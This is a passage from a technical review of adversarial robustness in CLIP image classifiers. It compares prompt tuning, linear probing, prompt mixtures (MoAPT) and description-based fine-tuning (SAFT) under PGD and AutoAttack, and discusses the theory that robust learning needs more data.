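As the number of images per class increases from 1 to 16, robust accuracy rises by 47 points and clean accuracy by 21. Robust accuracy also gains more in log-odds, in errors removed and relative to its starting level. The numbers of learned values and vectors per class stay the same. Robustness can therefore improve much more than clean accuracy without richer class representations.

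With a frozen encoder, more data improved clean and robust accuracy about equally in log-odds, whereas here it improved robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy. The extra robustness may come from better image features, which prompt tuning cannot provide. But the two experiments also use different attacks, starting weights and datasets, and Ghiasvand and colleagues likewise trained for longer when they had more images.

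### Class vectors without a text encoder

A prompt can give a class only those text features that the text encoder can produce. Adversarial linear probing removes this restriction. It discards the text encoder and the class names, and learns one vector $v_k$ per class directly from attacked images, usually along with a constant $b_k$:

$$s_k(x) = f(x)\cdot v_k + b_k$$

A linear layer can copy any classifier that a prompt produces. If each $v_k$ is the prompt's text feature for class $k$, scaled to length one, and every $b_k$ is zero, the scores equal CLIP's cosines multiplied by the length of the image feature. That length is the same for all classes, so the prediction doesn't change.

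For 100 classes, linear probing learns 51,200 values, about six times as many as a shared prompt of 16 vectors but only a sixteenth as many as class-specific prompts of that length. Ranking the methods by parameter count would therefore put linear probing between the two, although it restricts the class vectors least.

Li and colleagues tested this method, which they called partial adversarial fine-tuning. The last two columns show its lead over the shared prompt in percentage points.

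| Limit | Images per class | Clean | Robust | Retention | Clean lead | Robust lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 30.6% | 21.7% | 71% | −20.7 | −13.4 |
| 1/255 | 4 | 46.9% | 34.4% | 73% | −11.3 | −6.4 |
| 1/255 | 16 | 66.4% | 51.0% | 77% | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| 1/255 | all | 71.1% | 56.9% | 80% | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 19.2% | 8.5% | 44% | −13.9 | −2.9 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 32.4% | 13.9% | 43% | −9.4 | −1.3 |
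| 4/255 | 16 | 51.5% | 22.9% | 44% | +0.4 | +2.7 |
| 4/255 | all | 54.9% | 27.5% | 50% | 0.0 | +2.7 |

With all the data at 4/255, linear probing and the shared prompt both have a clean accuracy of 54.9%, but robust accuracy is 27.5% for linear probing and 24.8% for the shared prompt. Rescaling cannot remove this difference. The same pattern appears with 16 images per class and at the lower limit, where clean accuracy differs by at most 0.4 points and linear probing is two to three points more robust.

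This comparison is the study's best evidence that robustness benefits from a richer class representation when clean accuracy does not. But it only supports giving training more freedom in where it places each class vector, since both methods store one vector per class and draw flat boundaries. It doesn't test storing more vectors per class.

Class-specific prompts are about as robust as linear probing when trained on all the data (27.0% against 27.5% at 4/255, and 57.1% against 56.9% at 1/255). Their clean accuracy is 4.5 and 2.4 points higher, respectively. Since a linear layer could copy the class vectors those prompts produce, its lower clean accuracy must come from how training chose its vectors. That could also explain why linear probing is more robust than the shared prompt.

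With one image per class, linear probing does much worse than hand-written prompts, which need no training images from the dataset. Without the text encoder, the classifier can't use what CLIP learned about the word "beagle" and has to learn the class from a single photograph. Yet linear probing's retention at 4/255 is 44%, higher than the shared prompt's 34%. Most of the images it labels correctly may be easy ones that are also hard to attack. At 1/255, its retention rises with the amount of data much as the shared prompt's does, but at 4/255 it stays almost flat until the full training set is used.

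Linear probing and prompt tuning reached matching accuracies, but differences in training make the two methods harder to compare. Li and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 0.1 for linear probing and 0.002 for prompt tuning. On datasets other than ImageNet, they also trained the linear layer for at most half as many epochs as the prompts. These settings may suit each method, but they could also lead to different trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy.

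The scale of the scores also differs, because CLIP's temperature is fixed, whereas a linear layer can increase its scores by lengthening its vectors. The scale affects how much each attacked image contributes to the training loss. It can also affect how well PGD works, since the gradient of the loss shrinks when a classifier is very confident. Li and colleagues tested their prompts with AutoAttack but did not test linear probing with it, so some of linear probing's apparent robustness might disappear under a stronger attack.

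Linear probing and the shared prompt had the same average accuracy, but their accuracy differed on individual datasets. On ImageNet, linear probing underfitted even with 100 images per class, and increasing the passes from 20 to 50 didn't help, so it must have done better than the shared prompt on some other datasets to reach the same average. With the ResNet-50 encoder, the averages differed too. At 16 images per class and a perturbation limit of 1/255, linear probing had 0.8 points more robust accuracy than the shared prompt (39.1% against 38.3%) but 8.3 points less clean accuracy (50.1% against 58.4%).

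### Other kinds of images and new classes

A richer class representation may also fit one collection of photographs too closely. Li and colleagues tuned each method on ImageNet with 16 images per class, using four learned vectors for the prompts, then tested it on four other collections that share ImageNet's classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy at 4/255, in percent.

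| Test images | Hand-written | Shared | Class-specific | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39.9 / 10.3 | 40.8 / 12.3 | 37.2 / 9.5 | 31.9 / 12.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 32.7 / 7.5 | 33.2 / 9.0 | 28.9 / 6.7 | 25.6 / 9.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 17.4 / 7.2 | 18.4 / 8.0 | 12.7 / 4.8 | 10.0 / 5.1 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 21.5 / 5.8 | 22.7 / 7.0 | 15.1 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 4.6 |
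| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 9.2 / 1.2 | 9.3 / 1.5 | 7.2 / 0.6 | 5.6 / 0.9 |

Class-specific context is worse than the hand-written prompts in every row, on both measures. On ImageNet it keeps about 93% of their clean accuracy and 92% of their robust accuracy, but on ImageNet-R it keeps only 70% and 62%. Its class vectors seem to have adapted to details of ImageNet photographs that don't carry over to drawings and paintings. Robust accuracy falls by a larger proportion than clean accuracy, although clean accuracy loses more percentage points.

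Linear probing is the most robust method on ImageNet and on the newly collected photographs, but less robust than the hand-written prompts on the other three collections. Its advantage therefore extends to similar photographs but not to very different images. But ImageNet is a hard test for both methods because the encoder already suits the hand-written prompts there. Richer representations might have done better if the tuning had used a dataset such as Flowers102.

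Only a shared context can transfer to new classes, because class-specific prompts and linear layers have no vectors for classes outside their training set. Li and colleagues tuned one shared vector on ImageNet, with 100 images per class, and used it unchanged on the ten other datasets. Average clean accuracy was 32.5%, against 32.3% with hand-written prompts, while robust accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.1%. OxfordPets alone accounts for 0.8 of the 1.8 points gained. Robustness improved at almost the same clean accuracy even though the tuned prompt has the same number of text features per class as the hand-written ones and is usually shorter.

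Even a shared prompt can become too specialised. Chen and colleagues tuned prompts on some of the Caltech101 classes at 4/255 and tracked the loss under attack during training. Both this loss and its gap from the loss without an attack grew for the unseen classes but hardly changed for the classes used in training. Li and colleagues may have avoided much of this problem by tuning only one vector on a thousand classes.

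## Evidence from several prompts or descriptions per class

The classifiers with longer or class-specific prompts all store one vector per class. The circle example and the theorems about clusters instead support using several vectors per class, combined in a way that depends on the image. Zhao and colleagues built such a classifier and tested it on the same 11 datasets as Li and colleagues. They published it in May 2025 as adversarial mixture prompt tuning and renamed it *MoAPT* when they revised the paper in December. The accuracies below come from the May version.

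### Prompts weighted by the image

*MoAPT* is based on the idea that attacks push image features in many different directions, so a single prompt cannot align with all of them and overfits to the attacked images it was trained on. *TAME* makes the same case for mixtures of prompts fitted at test time. However, an image is classified correctly whenever its class's text feature is closer to it than the other classes' text features are, even if the match is not close. Ordinary photographs of a class also vary, so the argument shows a greater need for several prompts under attack only if attacks scatter image features more than ordinary variation does.

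The classifier learns $J$ prompts, and the text encoder turns each into a text feature $u_{kj}$ for every class $k$. A small network called the router takes the image feature and produces one number $r_j(x)$ per prompt. A softmax converts these numbers into weights, and the classifier uses the weighted sum of the text features as its class vector:

$$a_j(x)=\frac{\exp(r_j(x)/\tau_r)}{\sum_{i=1}^{J}\exp(r_i(x)/\tau_r)}, \qquad v_k(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}a_j(x)\,u_{kj}$$

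The score of class $k$ is the cosine between $f(x)$ and $v_k(x)$. All classes share the same weights, but they differ between images. The constant $\tau_r$ is the router's own temperature, and a higher value makes the weights more equal.

The earlier example with foxes and wolves shows how the router can help. Suppose the first prompt places "fox" at 0° and the second places it at 80°, while both place "wolf" at 50°. With equal weights, the fox vector points to 40°, so a photograph of an Arctic fox at 80° is closer to "wolf" than to "fox". If the router gives the second prompt a weight of 0.9 for this photograph, the fox vector moves to 74° and the classifier labels the photograph correctly.

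The router also gives an attacker a new target. A perturbation that makes the weights equal again returns the fox vector to 40°, and the photograph is again classified as a wolf even if its own feature has hardly moved. Zhao and colleagues train the prompts and the router together on attacked images, which should make such attacks harder.

The experiments used eight prompts of 16 vectors each, but only three on ImageNet, SUN397 and StanfordCars to save computation. With a shared context, eight prompts have 65,536 learned values, compared with 8,192 for one, and the router adds more. The image encoder was the usual ViT-B/32 with TeCoA weights, and the attack limit was 4/255.

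### An ablation that fits the hypothesis

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of prompts on Caltech101, with 16 images per class. "Robust" means accuracy under the usual 100-step PGD attack.

| Prompts | Clean | Robust | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.29% | 56.75% | 65.8% |
| 3 | 86.98% | 59.55% | 68.5% |
| 5 | 87.66% | 59.67% | 68.1% |
| 8 | 87.01% | 60.12% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 86.98% | 60.04% | 69.0% |

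Using eight prompts per class instead of one raises clean accuracy by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 3.4 points. Robust accuracy also gains more in log-odds (0.14 against 0.06) and in the share of errors removed (8% against 5%). Taken alone, these results are what we would expect if robustness benefits more from richer class representations than clean accuracy does.

Most of the gain does not require the router. With eight prompts and no router, clean accuracy was 87.14% and robust accuracy 59.19%, so 2.4 of the 3.4 points came from a mixture whose weights are the same for every image. Like any fixed average of text features, such a mixture amounts to one vector per class, so the boundaries between classes are flat. The router added 0.9 points of robust accuracy. Varying its temperature between 0.3 and 1 changed robust accuracy by about half a point, with no steady trend.

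A bigger problem with the comparison is that Zhao and colleagues say the ablation uses class-specific prompts, but its one-prompt row is identical, to two decimal places, to the result for a single *shared* prompt in their main table. If the rows with several prompts really are class-specific, they differ from the baseline in both the number of prompts and the type of context, so some of the gain may come from the change of context. If the label is wrong and every row uses shared prompts, the eight-prompt result should match the main table, where the mixture has a robust accuracy of 57.69%. That is 2.4 points below the figure in the ablation and only 0.94 points above a single prompt. Clean accuracy in the main table rises by 0.85 points, so the asymmetry between robust and clean gains on Caltech101 almost disappears.

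The tables contain another oddity. For hand-written prompts on the texture dataset DTD, the main table gives an accuracy of 11.17% under PGD and 20.51% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, so one of these numbers is probably wrong. These oddities are a reason for some caution about small differences in the tables.

### Eleven datasets in place of one

The table below shows the mixture's average gain over a single prompt, in percentage points, across all 11 datasets and with EuroSAT excluded.

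| Context and training data | Clean, all 11 | Robust, all 11 | Clean, without EuroSAT | Robust, without EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, 16 images per class | +0.78 | +0.68 | +1.59 | +0.83 |
| Shared, all data | +1.74 | +2.16 | +1.97 | +1.07 |
| Class-specific, all data | −1.04 | +0.27 | −1.14 | +0.25 |

With 16 images per class and a shared context, clean and robust accuracy gain about the same. Robust accuracy gains slightly more in log-odds (0.04 against 0.03), but clean accuracy gains more in the share of errors removed (1.6% against 0.9%). Robust accuracy rises by more than clean accuracy on six datasets and by less on four, and both fall on EuroSAT. The largest gain is on StanfordCars, where clean accuracy rises by 6.9 points and robust accuracy by 1.6.

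When training uses all the data, the mixture raises average robust accuracy more than average clean accuracy only because of EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes. The mixture adds about 13 points of robust accuracy on that dataset and hardly changes clean accuracy. Over the other ten datasets, clean accuracy gains nearly twice as many points as robust accuracy. EuroSAT also shifts the 16-shot averages in favor of robust accuracy, because the mixture loses 7.3 points of clean accuracy on EuroSAT but only 0.8 points of robust accuracy. Something about EuroSAT may make several prompts useful against attacks, but one dataset is too little evidence for a general rule.

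The results change little under AutoAttack, where the mixture with a shared context gains 0.87 points with 16 images per class and 1.58 points with all the data.

The class-specific result is harder to dismiss, because clean accuracy falls while robust accuracy rises, and the two changes have opposite directions on any scale. But the rise is only 0.27 points (0.23 under AutoAttack). In Li and colleagues' experiments, moving the class name to a different place in the prompt changed robust accuracy by up to 0.2 points. Robust accuracy rose on only six of the 11 datasets, fell on four and stayed the same on Food101. Nearly two thirds of the drop in clean accuracy comes from the datasets of cars and aircraft.

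The fall in clean accuracy must come from training rather than extra capacity, because eight prompts could all be copies of the single prompt. Training length may explain part of the fall, at least in the 16-shot comparison. The single shared prompt's average clean accuracy, 51.06%, is identical to the figure Li and colleagues published, so Zhao and colleagues probably reused that result or those prompts. Li and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the data on most datasets with 16 images per class, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained the mixture for 50.

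The mixture's small gain with class-specific prompts is also a clue to why it helps shared prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that class-specific prompts already have enough parameters to generalise fairly well. Mixing eight shared prompts, like lengthening one, lets training reach combinations of class vectors that a single short prompt cannot. Class-specific prompts hardly need that help, so for them the mixture mainly adds dependence on the image. If that dependence were important for robustness, the gain should have persisted with class-specific prompts, but it nearly vanished.

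### New classes

Zhao and colleagues also tuned shared prompts on all the Caltech101 training images and used them unchanged on nine other datasets, which did not include ImageNet. Moving from one prompt to the mixture raised average clean accuracy from 14.75% to 18.39% and robust accuracy from 3.39% to 4.89%.

EuroSAT distorts this average too. Robust accuracy on it rises from 1.14% to 10.67%, which accounts for 1.06 points of the 1.50-point average gain. But the mixture's clean accuracy on EuroSAT is only 11.43%, so it may be giving nearly every image the same label. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have an accuracy of roughly 10% on ten classes, and no attack could lower it.

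On the other eight datasets, the mixture adds 4.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.5 points of robust accuracy. Clean accuracy gains more on every scale considered so far, including relative to its starting level (29%, against 13% for robust accuracy). On OxfordPets, clean accuracy rises from 30% to 45% while robust accuracy falls by a point.

Neither kind of prompt transfers well. The hand-written prompts in Zhao and colleagues' main table average 27.4% clean and 6.7% robust accuracy over the same nine datasets. Tuning on Caltech101 lowers both accuracies, and the mixture recovers part of the loss, mostly in clean accuracy.

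### More prompts or a longer prompt

*MoAPT*'s central observation is that adding prompts improves robustness more than lengthening a single prompt does. Zhao and colleagues compared the two using the same number of learned values, for example four prompts of 16 vectors each against one of 64.

In the two comparisons, the shorter, more numerous prompts led by 4.56 and 6.43 percentage points on clean accuracy, and by 3.88 and 4.34 points on robust accuracy. The observation therefore holds for robustness, but the lead in percentage points is larger for clean accuracy. Robust accuracy starts lower, so its relative gain may have been larger.

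The leads are also surprisingly large, given that the full mixture beat a single 16-vector prompt by at most 1.74 points of clean accuracy over the 11 datasets. A lead of 6.43 points over a 64-vector prompt therefore probably comes more from the long prompt training badly than from any benefit of storing four text features. Zhao and colleagues conclude that long prompts are difficult to learn.

### A theorem about weights

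Zhao and colleagues back the router with a theorem. Take an attacked image with label $y$, and let $R_j$ be the error risk of prompt $j$ on it, which one can think of as its loss. All the weights start at $1/J$. One step of gradient descent lowers each weight in proportion to that prompt's risk, with step size $\eta$, and a softmax then makes the weights add up to one. The result is

$$a_j=\frac{e^{-\eta R_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{J}e^{-\eta R_i}}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{J}a_jR_j \;<\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}R_j$$

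The inequality holds whenever the risks are not all equal, because prompts with a lower risk get a higher weight, which makes the weighted average lower than the plain one. For example, with two prompts, risks of 1 and 2, and $\eta=1$, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the average risk falls from 1.5 to 1.27.

Every line of the proof still holds if one replaces the attacked image with an unperturbed one. If the two risks on a clean photograph are 0.2 and 0.4, the same calculation lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.29. The theorem therefore gives as much reason to use a router for ordinary classification as for robust classification.

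An asymmetry could still follow if we also assume that attacks make prompts disagree more. The two examples show that the improvement is larger when the prompts' risks are further apart. Attacks might well have this effect, but that is an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem applies only loosely to the classifier for other reasons too. The ideal weights depend on the true label, which isn't available to the router at test time. The theorem averages the risks of separate prompts, whereas the classifier averages their text features and then makes one prediction. The theorem also compares unequal with equal weights for the same $J$ prompts. One well-trained prompt could have a lower risk than either average, so the theorem doesn't show that several prompts are better than one.

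### Training the image encoder on descriptions

Zhang and colleagues enrich the class representations with descriptive text and fine-tune the image encoder, a method they call semantic-aware adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT). The method grew out of a test on six ImageNet animal classes, in which they built perturbations to lower each image's similarity to the usual template. That similarity fell for every image, but the images' average similarity to a set of descriptions fell in only 64.8% of cases. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an encoder trained against such perturbations learns to resist attacks on one particular phrase.

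SAFT keeps only the five generated descriptions closest to the bare class name, to remove errors such as a dog with wings. Each training step then perturbs an image of class $y$ so as to raise the loss

$$L=-\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,u_{yj}\big)$$

and adjusts the image encoder to lower it again. The text encoder stays frozen. Because the weights in this average are fixed, even five descriptions give the encoder a single target per class. A sixth description would move the target without adding another.

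The descriptions also seem to be used only to train the encoder, with the classifier then comparing each test image to one ordinary template per class. Zhang and colleagues list test accuracies for 13 templates. The accuracies for "This is a photo of a …" match their main results to two decimal places on all four datasets that appear in both tables, and also match the five-description row of their ablation.

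The prompt-tuning experiments freeze the image encoder, so differences in accuracy must come from the text features. In SAFT, the text features at test time are always the same, so differences must come from the image encoder. SAFT can therefore show whether training with richer text produces a better encoder, but not whether a robust classifier needs to store a richer representation of each class.

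Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested on 15 other datasets under a 100-step PGD attack at 1/255. The fairest baseline is TGA-ZSR, an earlier method that trains with one template, because SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR's loss. SAFT has two versions. In the first, a language model writes the descriptions from the class name alone. In the second, a model is also given five example images and describes what is distinctive about the class.

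| Method | Text in training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | one template | 43.08% | 26.00% |
| TGA-ZSR | one template | 54.58% | 31.50% |
| SAFT, from class names | five descriptions | 55.27% | 35.35% |
| SAFT, from names and images | five descriptions | 56.01% | 33.78% |

The first version of SAFT gains 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.9 points of robust accuracy over TGA-ZSR. On Tiny-ImageNet itself, clean accuracy falls by 3.4 points while robust accuracy rises by 5.4, so the asymmetry there doesn't depend on the scale used to measure accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on the full ImageNet for a single pass, the gains on the other datasets were 0.7 points in clean accuracy and 1.9 in robust accuracy. Training with descriptions therefore seems to help robust accuracy more than clean accuracy on these photographs.

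The pattern reverses for pictures that look very different from photographs. On a collection of hand-drawn sketches, SAFT raises clean accuracy from 36.80% to 43.85% and robust accuracy from 27.05% to 29.75%. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and cartoons, it raises clean accuracy by 6.1 points and robust accuracy by 3.2. On both datasets, the gain in clean accuracy is also larger when measured in log-odds or as the share of errors removed.

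More informative descriptions don't give a consistent advantage either. When the encoder was trained on Tiny-ImageNet, descriptions based on images produced higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than descriptions based on names alone. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, they produced higher accuracy on both.

### The number of descriptions

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of descriptions from one to ten. The table shows averages over Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of small photographs. Each number is the average of three training runs.

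| Descriptions per class | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.63% | 50.26% |
| 2 | 76.80% | 50.77% |
| 3 | 76.88% | 43.87% |
| 4 | 77.04% | 45.35% |
| 5 | 77.46% | 53.21% |
| 6 | 77.45% | 48.62% |
| 7 | 77.34% | 45.16% |
| 8 | 77.15% | 48.14% |
| 9 | 77.41% | 46.47% |
| 10 | 77.79% | 45.11% |

Clean accuracy stays within a 1.2-point range and rises slightly as descriptions are added. Robust accuracy varies by more than nine points with no clear trend. Linear fits give slopes of +0.1 points per description for clean accuracy and −0.4 for robust accuracy, but the robust figures scatter too widely around their line for its slope to mean much.

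On the same four datasets, TGA-ZSR averages 78.2% clean and 47.1% robust accuracy with its single template. SAFT's robust accuracy is already 3.2 points higher with one description, so about half of its eventual 6.2-point lead does not come from using several descriptions per class. With three, four, seven, nine or ten descriptions, SAFT is less robust than TGA-ZSR.

This also weakens the main result. Zhang and colleagues chose five descriptions because that number did best in this comparison, and then used it everywhere. These four datasets are also in the main results, so the choice probably inflates SAFT's reported performance there. With six descriptions, SAFT's robust accuracy on the four datasets would have been 4.6 points lower.

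It's not clear why robust accuracy changes so erratically with the number of descriptions. Chance variation between runs seems too small to explain it. For SAFT with five descriptions, the standard deviation of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.3 points, while going from four descriptions to five raised robust accuracy by ten points. The content of the descriptions isn't an obvious explanation either. SAFT ranks them and adds the next one on the list, so the fifth makes up only a fifth of the average and the sixth only a sixth. Small changes to the target may trigger instability in training.

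### Sensitivity and need

Robust accuracy is more sensitive than clean accuracy to the text that SAFT trains on. It is also more sensitive to which language model writes that text. When Zhang and colleagues generated descriptions with four small models, clean accuracy over the same four datasets ranged from 77.1% to 77.6%, while robust accuracy ranged from 47.9% to 53.0%. They conclude that the quality of the descriptions drives robustness.

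Robustness is sensitive to the choice of text, but that does not mean it needs several descriptions per class. One description gave the third-highest robust accuracy of the ten settings, at 94% of the best, when it should have done poorly if robustness needed several. A single text is enough if it is well chosen, though a bad choice of the same length can greatly reduce robustness. The filter, which keeps the descriptions closest to the bare class name, also supports this conclusion, improving robust accuracy by 1.7 points and clean accuracy by 0.8 on the 15 unseen datasets. Li and colleagues likewise improved on hand-written prompts with a single learned vector, without adding text features.

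The 13 test templates change the class representation but not the encoder, so they show how sensitive clean and robust accuracy are to the representation alone. Zhang and colleagues averaged the results over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. For SAFT, clean accuracy ranged from 75.0% to 78.8% and robust accuracy from 50.0% to 53.4%. For TGA-ZSR, clean accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 78.7% and robust accuracy from 43.6% to 46.8%. Clean accuracy varied at least as much as robust accuracy for both encoders.

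Clean and robust accuracy also mostly rose and fell together across templates. With SAFT's encoder, the same four templates ranked lowest on both. They described the object as "my", "plastic", "toy" or "clean", words that narrow the class to some of its members. A template that places the class vector badly for ordinary photographs also seems to place it badly for attacked ones.

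## Explanations from scarce data, the training objective and shortcuts

Robust accuracy can rise substantially while every class keeps a single text feature. In Li and colleagues' tests at 4/255, the robust accuracy of a shared prompt rose from 11.4% with one training image per class to 24.8% with the full training set. Something besides the richness of class representations must therefore also limit robustness. Researchers have proposed at least three other causes: too few training images, an unsuitable training objective, and prompts that rely on shortcuts.

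### Too few training images

If robustness required richer class representations, robust accuracy with a simple representation should level off no matter how many training images are added. If the problem is scarce data, robust accuracy should keep rising with more images, even with the same representation, and clean accuracy should level off earlier.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, supplied the theory for the data explanation. In their main example, the two classes are clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$:

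$$y\in\{-1,+1\}, \qquad x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\,\sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma\approx c\,d^{1/4}$$

A typical entry of $\theta^*$ has size 1, so when there are many dimensions, the noise $\sigma$ is much larger than the signal in any one coordinate.

Suppose $d$ = 10,000, $\sigma=5$, and every entry of $\theta^*$ is +1 or −1. A learner with only one example can multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. A new example then scores about 10,000 on average in favour of its correct class, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.25 can lower that score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Noise makes up most of each weight, so this sum is about 40,700. The attacker can therefore lower the score by about 10,200, slightly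 more than its average, which reduces robust accuracy to about one half.

Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights but leaves the signal unchanged. The attacker can now remove only about 5,400 of the 10,000, and robust accuracy also exceeds 99.9%. The classifier still has one flat boundary and the same number of weights.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this gap is unavoidable. For attack limits $\varepsilon$ between $d^{-1/4}/4$ and 1/4, the number $n$ of examples that robust learning needs satisfies

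$$\frac{c_1}{\log d}\;\le\;\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}\;\le\;c_2$$

for some constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, whereas one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. Below that range, one example is enough for robustness too.

The lower bound comes from an attacker who has seen the same examples as the learner. A few noisy examples give little evidence about each entry of $\theta^*$, so the best estimate of the class centre has small entries. If every entry is below $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract this estimate from examples of one class and add it to examples of the other. The two classes are then identical given what the learner knows, so no classifier can beat guessing on average.

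This holds for every learning algorithm and every kind of classifier, so storing more vectors per class would not help. With enough examples, one vector per class is sufficient. The task therefore supports Schmidt and colleagues' hypothesis that robust learning takes more examples, but not Nakkiran's hypothesis that robust classifiers must be more complex.

Schmidt and colleagues also describe a task in which a richer rule can replace the extra data. Every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class with probability $1/2+\tau$, where $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough for clean accuracy. A linear classifier needs roughly $\sqrt{d}$ examples for robustness, and cannot be robust once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$. But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's similar task, one example is enough for robustness at any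 $\varepsilon$ below 1.

Scarce data and insufficient richness can therefore be two descriptions of the same problem. In this task, though, the remedy changes the input before it is compared with any class. Schmidt and colleagues tried this on MNIST by replacing a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding step. The network then needed far fewer images to become robust, even though the change reduced its capacity. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not close to black and white.

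They also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 images of house numbers. For each subset, they kept the best result across several training attacks and, on SVHN, across two network sizes. Reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy, and on SVHN clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

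Li and colleagues' results with shared prompts fit this pattern only in part. Robust accuracy was still rising at the largest training sets, but clean accuracy did not level off first.

*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of prompt on a standard CLIP encoder, with an attack limit of 1/255. The paper's own method, few-shot adversarial prompt learning (FAP), adds learned vectors to the layers of both encoders, so it changes both image and text features. The text-only baseline leaves the image features unchanged. The table shows averages over the 11 datasets and three training runs.

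| Images per class | FAP: clean | FAP: robust | Text only: clean | Text only: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4% | 7.9% | 52.0% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 53.4% | 19.6% | 56.4% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 62.2% | 29.5% | 58.7% | 5.7% |
| 16 | 65.3% | 34.6% | 60.7% | 6.4% |

With FAP, going from 8 to 16 images adds 3.2 points of clean accuracy and 5.1 points of robust accuracy. Clean accuracy therefore seems to level off first, although the extra images remove a similar share of errors in both cases (8% of clean errors and 7% of robust errors).

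With text prompts alone, sixteen times as many images raise robust accuracy by less than three points. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, likewise found that text-only prompts on a standard encoder gained little robustness from up to 64 images per class. More data cannot make such an encoder's image features less fragile.

### Same class representation, different training

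If robustness depends mainly on the training objective, one classifier could be much more robust than another with equally rich class representations. Comparing two ways of attacking the training images shows such a difference.

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPT against an attacker who did not know about the prompt tuning. AdvPT attacks each training image only once, before tuning begins. The attack pushes the image feature away from its original position without using any text. AdvPT then stores the new features, discards the image encoder, and tunes a shared prompt to classify the features. This takes far less computation than Li and colleagues' adversarial prompt tuning, which runs a new attack on every batch using the current prompts.

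In Zhao and colleagues' 16-shot comparison at 4/255, AdvPT averaged 52.96% clean and 13.13% robust accuracy, while adversarial prompt tuning with fresh attacks averaged 51.06% and 20.26%. Both methods give each class one text feature, yet fresh attacks add 7.1 points of robust accuracy. Replacing one shared prompt with a mixture of eight added only 0.7 points in the same setting.

The likely reason is that AdvPT's stored perturbations don't depend on the prompts, while the test attack targets the tuned prompts directly. Attacks usually do the most damage when they use the classifier's own prompt, so AdvPT trains on easier perturbations than those in the test.

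Some changes to the training attack matter less. When Zhou and colleagues added a term to their attack that pushed the attacked image feature further from the original, robust accuracy on the training classes stayed at 38.1%.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the training images can matter more than how freely training can place the class vectors. A linear layer trained on unperturbed images had at most 13.8% accuracy on each of seven datasets under a 40-step attack on a ViT-B/16 encoder. AdvPT's prompts allow less freedom but were trained on attacked images, and they reached between 27.2% and 55.4% on the same datasets. The attack ignored the class vectors, which made it weak but equally hard for both classifiers.

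### Movement along the trade-off

Fresh attacks also lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points compared with AdvPT. Many training objectives can exchange one kind of accuracy for the other, so a gain in robust accuracy may only mean that a method has settled on a different balance. Zhou and colleagues' loss makes this exchange explicit. In simplified form, it is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

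The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the unperturbed image. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities. Raising $\lambda$ increases the weight on stable predictions relative to correct ones.

Zhou and colleagues trained on half of each dataset's classes, with 16 images per class, and varied $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2.5 lowered clean accuracy on these classes from 71.95% to 68.44% and raised robust accuracy from 36.31% to 41.38%. The retention ratio rose from 50% to 60%, a larger change than most of those between prompts of different richness. Both accuracies fell when $\lambda$ was raised above 2.5.

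A gain in robust accuracy is merely movement along the trade-off if the older method could have made the same exchange by changing such a weight. A method that raises one accuracy without lowering the other has done more than move along the trade-off. Fresh attacks fall between these cases, with robust accuracy 7.1 points higher than AdvPT's and clean accuracy 1.9 points lower. That is a better rate of exchange than Zhou and colleagues got by raising $\lambda$, which added 5.1 points of robust accuracy and lost 3.5 points of clean accuracy. But the two experiments used different encoders and attack limits, and nobody seems to have measured AdvPT's own trade-off.

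Zhou and colleagues also compared losses with the form of the prompts fixed. Training with only cross-entropy on attacked images gave 57.96% clean accuracy and 30.10% robust accuracy on the training classes. Their full loss, which also encourages the attacked and original image features to differ, raised these to 70.60% and 39.15%. Because both rose, this looks like a genuine improvement.

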